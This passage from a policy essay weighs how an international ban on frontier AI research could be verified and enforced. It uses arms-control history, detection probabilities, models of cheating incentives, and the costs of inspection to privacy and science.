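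Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores and the ceiling because they seemed plausible, and describe the model as a way to structure thinking, not to predict. They support their rate of attempts partly by counting secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out undiscovered ones. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but it should cut the risk by only about 6% under their own formula.

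The general pattern could still apply to covert AI projects. Better algorithms would steadily shrink the cluster a project had to hide, while inspectors would get new powers only when governments agreed to them. In the model, when concealment is improving quickly, making a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making the upgrade twice as large. A research ban, however, would stop commercial laboratories from making concealment easier for everyone.

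## How much certainty is enough?

No search can prove that a secret AI project doesn't exist, but governments have signed arms treaties despite the same problem. When the American secretary of state George Shultz defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1988, he conceded that there is "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" (quoted in Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*).

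American negotiators have traditionally asked for "adequate" or "effective" verification. Their usual standard is the Baker-Nitze test, named after two senior officials. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, verification passes the test if verifiers could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Small violations count if they add up to a significant one.

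*The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that a nervous government might demand a 90% chance of catching a secret nuclear test, while another might think 30% is enough to deter one. Engineers can calculate the chance that a sensor network will detect an explosion of a given size, but not how high that chance should be.

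People also disagree about which violations are significant. One proposal for a ban on making nuclear explosives counted verification as adequate if it would probably detect secret production equal to 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. But even 1% of the stockpile a year was enough for at least 1,000 bombs. Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, predicted that a president who called this standard adequate would end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

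AI chips would pose the same problem. Locating 99% of the world's 20 million frontier chips would be very hard, and the remaining 200,000 could still do 2,500 times as much computation in a year as the MIRI draft's training limit allows. It is hard to say how little precursor research would be too little to matter, because one good experiment might be enough.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. They asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three.

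Neither number came from a scientific calculation. In 1960 the Americans suggested 20 inspections, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. In late 1962 the Soviets believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered between two and four. Dean insisted the figure was eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that no interpreter was in the room. An April 1963 newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a Western compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

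The difference between three and seven inspections could have mattered, depending on how well seismographs narrowed the search. If one secret test were hidden among 50 suspicious tremors, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding the right place, and seven would have a 14% chance. If better instruments cut the list to ten, the chances would be 30% and 70%. A government that thought 30% enough to deter cheating could then have accepted Khrushchev's offer of three, but one that wanted 90% would have found even its own proposal of seven too low.

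The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued at the time that the gap made no real difference to either country and that a continued deadlock would show insincerity. But Khrushchev saw additional inspections as spying, and American officials disagreed about how many they needed. That July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without inspections, and kept testing underground.

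Opponents of a treaty can use this kind of uncertainty to block it. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) finds that governments agree on verification when the important players want a treaty and think the burden of checking it is tolerable. Players who don't want one make the technical problems harder to solve. The Reagan administration eventually announced that a complete test ban wasn't a priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily. SIPRI gives an earlier example from missile talks. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspections if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several warheads. The chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse.

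An AI company that opposed a research ban could describe some way to hide eight chips and ask how inspectors would find them. The objection would be correct, but governments would still have to decide whether the risk of eight hidden chips was a good enough reason to have no agreement.

### What an alarm would mean

Verifiers will also raise false alarms, and how often they do so affects what anyone can conclude from an alarm. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a country has a covert project. In a year, verifiers have a 70% chance of raising an alarm if the project exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

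Among 1,000 countries like this one, 50 would have covert projects, and verifiers would raise an alarm about 35 of them. They would also raise an alarm about 95 of the 950 innocent countries. Only 35 of the 130 alarms would be real, so an alarm raises the chance of a covert project from 5% to 27%. Verifiers would raise no alarm about the other 870 countries, 15 of which would have projects, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance to 1.7%.

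An alarm should therefore start an investigation. If a second check had the same error rates and erred independently of the first, a second alarm would raise the chance of a violation to 72%.

A vague research ban would produce more false alarms than a precise one. If a country has 200 lawful laboratories whose work looks a little like banned research, and each has a 0.05% chance of setting off a false alarm in a year, the country's false-alarm rate (the chance of at least one that year) is about 10%. If vaguer wording brought 800 laboratories under suspicion, the rate would be about 33%. The table also includes a very precise ban with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

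| False-alarm rate | Chance of a project after an alarm | Chance of a project after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 27% | 1.7% |
| 33% | 10% | 2.3% |

Vague wording in a ban has little effect on what verifiers can infer when there is no alarm, but it makes an alarm much less informative. In a coalition of 50 countries, verifiers would face about 16 false alarms a year instead of 5. A second check might not help much, because an inspector who visited a flagged laboratory would find real research that might or might not break the rule.

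The result also depends on what a government believed beforehand. If it started out 50% sure that its rival was cheating, an alarm would raise that to 88%, and silence would lower it only to 25%. So two governments could read the same clean report and reasonably disagree about whether to relax.

Inspections may not build trust over time. SIPRI describes an experiment in which student supervisors could watch one worker closely and the other hardly at all. Both workers produced the same amount, but the supervisors nearly always trusted the less-watched worker more, presumably because the other might have worked less if left alone. A country that passed every inspection for ten years could face the same suspicion.

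### Transparency and security

More intrusive inspections would reduce the uncertainty, but they also reveal things that have nothing to do with the treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is the main reason that governments so seldom agree to limit weapons. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Leaving out a discount for the future, the first state will comply if

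[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for complying, which a cheat loses when caught. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying.

If λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1, the right side is 2, and monitors need at least an 11% chance of detection in each period. If the weapon were twice as valuable, they would need 44%. The model assumes that everyone learns immediately when an effort succeeds, which might not be true of AI. If success stayed secret unless monitors found it, they would need roughly 20% in the first case and 50% in the second.

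Monitoring also has an upper limit. If inspectors learn too much about a country's weaknesses, the monitoring state may prefer exploiting those weaknesses to keeping the agreement. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow. Without the danger of exploitation, in the model, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

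Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. Iraq obstructed inspectors before the 2003 invasion partly because Saddam Hussein feared they would help the CIA overthrow him.

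The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows one way to verify a ban while protecting secrets. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own weapons factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the technical details of the permitted ones.

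A sensor like that would be harder to build for research. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on turning nuclear material into bombs would need far more intrusive inspections than a ban on producing it, because people can do the work quickly at many military bases. The same would be true of precursor research, and inspectors would often need to see the trade secret itself. A company can report how many operations a training run used without explaining its methods, but it can't show that a method is lawful without letting someone or something examine it.

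The model has no false alarms, so it probably understates the difficulty of a research ban. The paper suggests that a neutral monitor could look at everything and report only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust the monitor, and independent experts are scarce.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies these ideas to AI. One comes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military and civilian uses, and how closely it is tied to the rest of the economy. Missile silos are recognizably military and separate from civilian industry. Biotechnology is neither, since the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, in a factory full of unrelated secrets. Daley places large computing clusters in between. Research on algorithms is probably closer to biotechnology.

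Daley claims that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. A tool that detects forbidden training runs could also reveal, from harmless-looking reports, how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. The country might then share less data. Its rivals would be less certain that it was complying, and people who already disliked the agreement would demand stricter checks. Governments must also consider what a rival could learn by using future AI systems to analyse the data it stores today.

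This could happen, but it isn't inevitable. Satellites helped make the first American and Soviet missile limits possible because neither country had to admit inspectors. Whether a new tool helps probably depends on how much it reveals beyond compliance. Daley recommends designing systems to disclose only what the agreement requires and letting the inspected country check what the systems collected. Harack and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about a similar idea, special hardware that would let inspectors monitor chips without learning the chips' exact locations.

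These tools will take time to develop. Scientists spent two decades designing and testing the monitoring system for today's nuclear test ban treaty. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the appeal. It asked for the means to slow down, which is much less than a halt or a research ban, and people who disagree about those measures could support it.

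### Would frightened governments still cheat?

Supporters of a halt reply that governments would accept intrusive inspections if they thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A government that believed this might threaten to destroy a rival's data centres if the rival refused inspectors. Losing some trade secrets would seem minor by comparison, and perhaps neither country would even want a covert project.

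The objection is that each country would still gain by cheating alone. Suppose the United States and China agree on a limit, and either could secretly go one step beyond it. The step would give the cheat an advantage worth 10 units but add a 2% risk of a disaster that would do each country 300 units of harm. The cheat's expected loss would be 6 units, leaving it an expected net gain of 4. The other country would bear the same risk, and its relative position would worsen. If both cheated, they would face the extra danger without either gaining an advantage.

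If the step added a 10% risk, even a selfish government would lose 30 units on average by cheating, so cheating would make no sense. Fear can therefore prevent a large, reckless violation. But frightened governments would presumably set the limit lower, where the next step is less dangerous, and cheating could become tempting again.

The argument for cheating is weakest if nobody can tell how close AI development is to disaster. A government that thought any secret progress might lead straight to an uncontrollable system would have little to gain from cheating. But governments may disagree about the risk. One that privately put it at 1% could sign the agreement mainly to slow its rivals, and nobody could verify what its leaders believed.

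A government might also keep its word because it values its reputation, or because it expects spies to find a covert project and rivals to bomb it. Those are good reasons to think many states would comply, but inspections would still be needed, particularly if, as Daley warns, a large enough lead in AI might bring a permanent advantage. The leading country would then have the most to lose by giving up its lead.

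### After a violation

Someone also has to respond to a violation. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010), George Perkovich and James Acton argue that enforcement would be harder and more important than verification in a world without nuclear weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the agreement. An AI agreement would create the same reluctance, since accusing China or the United States of a violation could make the agreement collapse.

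The speed of the response could matter as much as its severity. Suppose a covert project needs 48 months and verifiers discover it in month 40. They take one month to confirm it, governments argue for six, and sanctions take a year to have an effect. The sanctions would start to work in month 59, almost a year after the project had finished. Daley says a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a training run only after someone has copied the model.

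Governments could save time by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond. Daley suggests starting with measures such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access. The first steps should be quick and easy to reverse, because the early evidence will often be wrong. In the example above, a government that bombed a data centre after one alarm would hit an innocent country almost three times out of four. Switching off the suspected chips for a week while inspectors investigated would do much less harm.

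The MIRI draft allows penalties that range from sanctions to the destruction of AI infrastructure. As with inspections, neither the United States nor China should be able to veto a finding against itself. To prevent a veto, the technical body could publish its finding without a vote. The agreed first steps would then begin automatically unless a large majority of the other members voted to stop them. Governments could still decide together on anything as serious as an attack.

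Penalties also deter only if a cheat expects to suffer them. Suppose verifiers have a 70% chance of catching a project and other governments have a 50% chance of acting on the discovery. The cheat then faces a 35% chance of punishment. If it could keep whatever it had built, the penalty would have to be almost three times its gain to deter it. If other governments were only 10% likely to act, the penalty would have to be about 14 times the gain.

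No ordinary sanction would be large enough to deter a government that expects AI to give it lasting dominance. Verifiers would do better to stop the project before it succeeds, by removing its chips and cutting off its power.

### Costs to science, privacy and dissent

The methods most likely to catch a small covert project would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. Officials might keep checking on former AI researchers for years after they left the field. Inspectors with access to a company's messages, some of whom would work for a foreign government, would see employees' medical problems, political opinions and complaints about managers as well as their research.

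False accusations could do lasting damage. SIPRI cites the Americans whom Senator Joseph McCarthy and others accused of communism in the 1950s, many of whom suffered even after being cleared. If verifiers wrongly accused just 0.1% of the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences each year, that would be 70 people, some of whom would probably lose their jobs.

Lawful science would suffer in less visible ways. A biologist might give up on improving a medical model because nobody could say whether the new training method was legal. Universities might tell their staff to avoid the whole area. Some of the lost work, such as interpretability research close to what the ban prohibits, could have made AI safer.

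A ban on publishing or teaching restricted research could also make the ban itself harder to criticize. A scientist who thought the ban rested on a technical mistake might have to describe a forbidden method to explain why. Authoritarian governments could accuse a dissident programmer of secret AI research and cite an international treaty as justification. Other countries might find it hard to object if they had asked for strict enforcement.

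Daley proposes two safeguards that would reduce these harms: a record that the inspected party can audit, and limits on how long verifiers keep data. Verifiers would still want to keep old satellite images in case a later tip made them useful, but they could delete private messages after a few months unless the messages were part of an open case.

The law could also prevent governments from using inspectors' findings to prosecute unrelated offences. People whom verifiers wrongly accused could get compensation. Researchers who ask whether a project is allowed should receive a binding answer within a few weeks. Only people who knowingly break the rules should face prison. Critics should be free to argue against the ban and to describe restricted work in general terms, even if the technical details remain secret.

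It would also help if a research ban lapsed after five years unless governments renewed it, because they would then have to reconsider whether the danger still justified the intrusion. But a cheat could wait for the ban to lapse, so governments would have to begin negotiating the renewal well before then.
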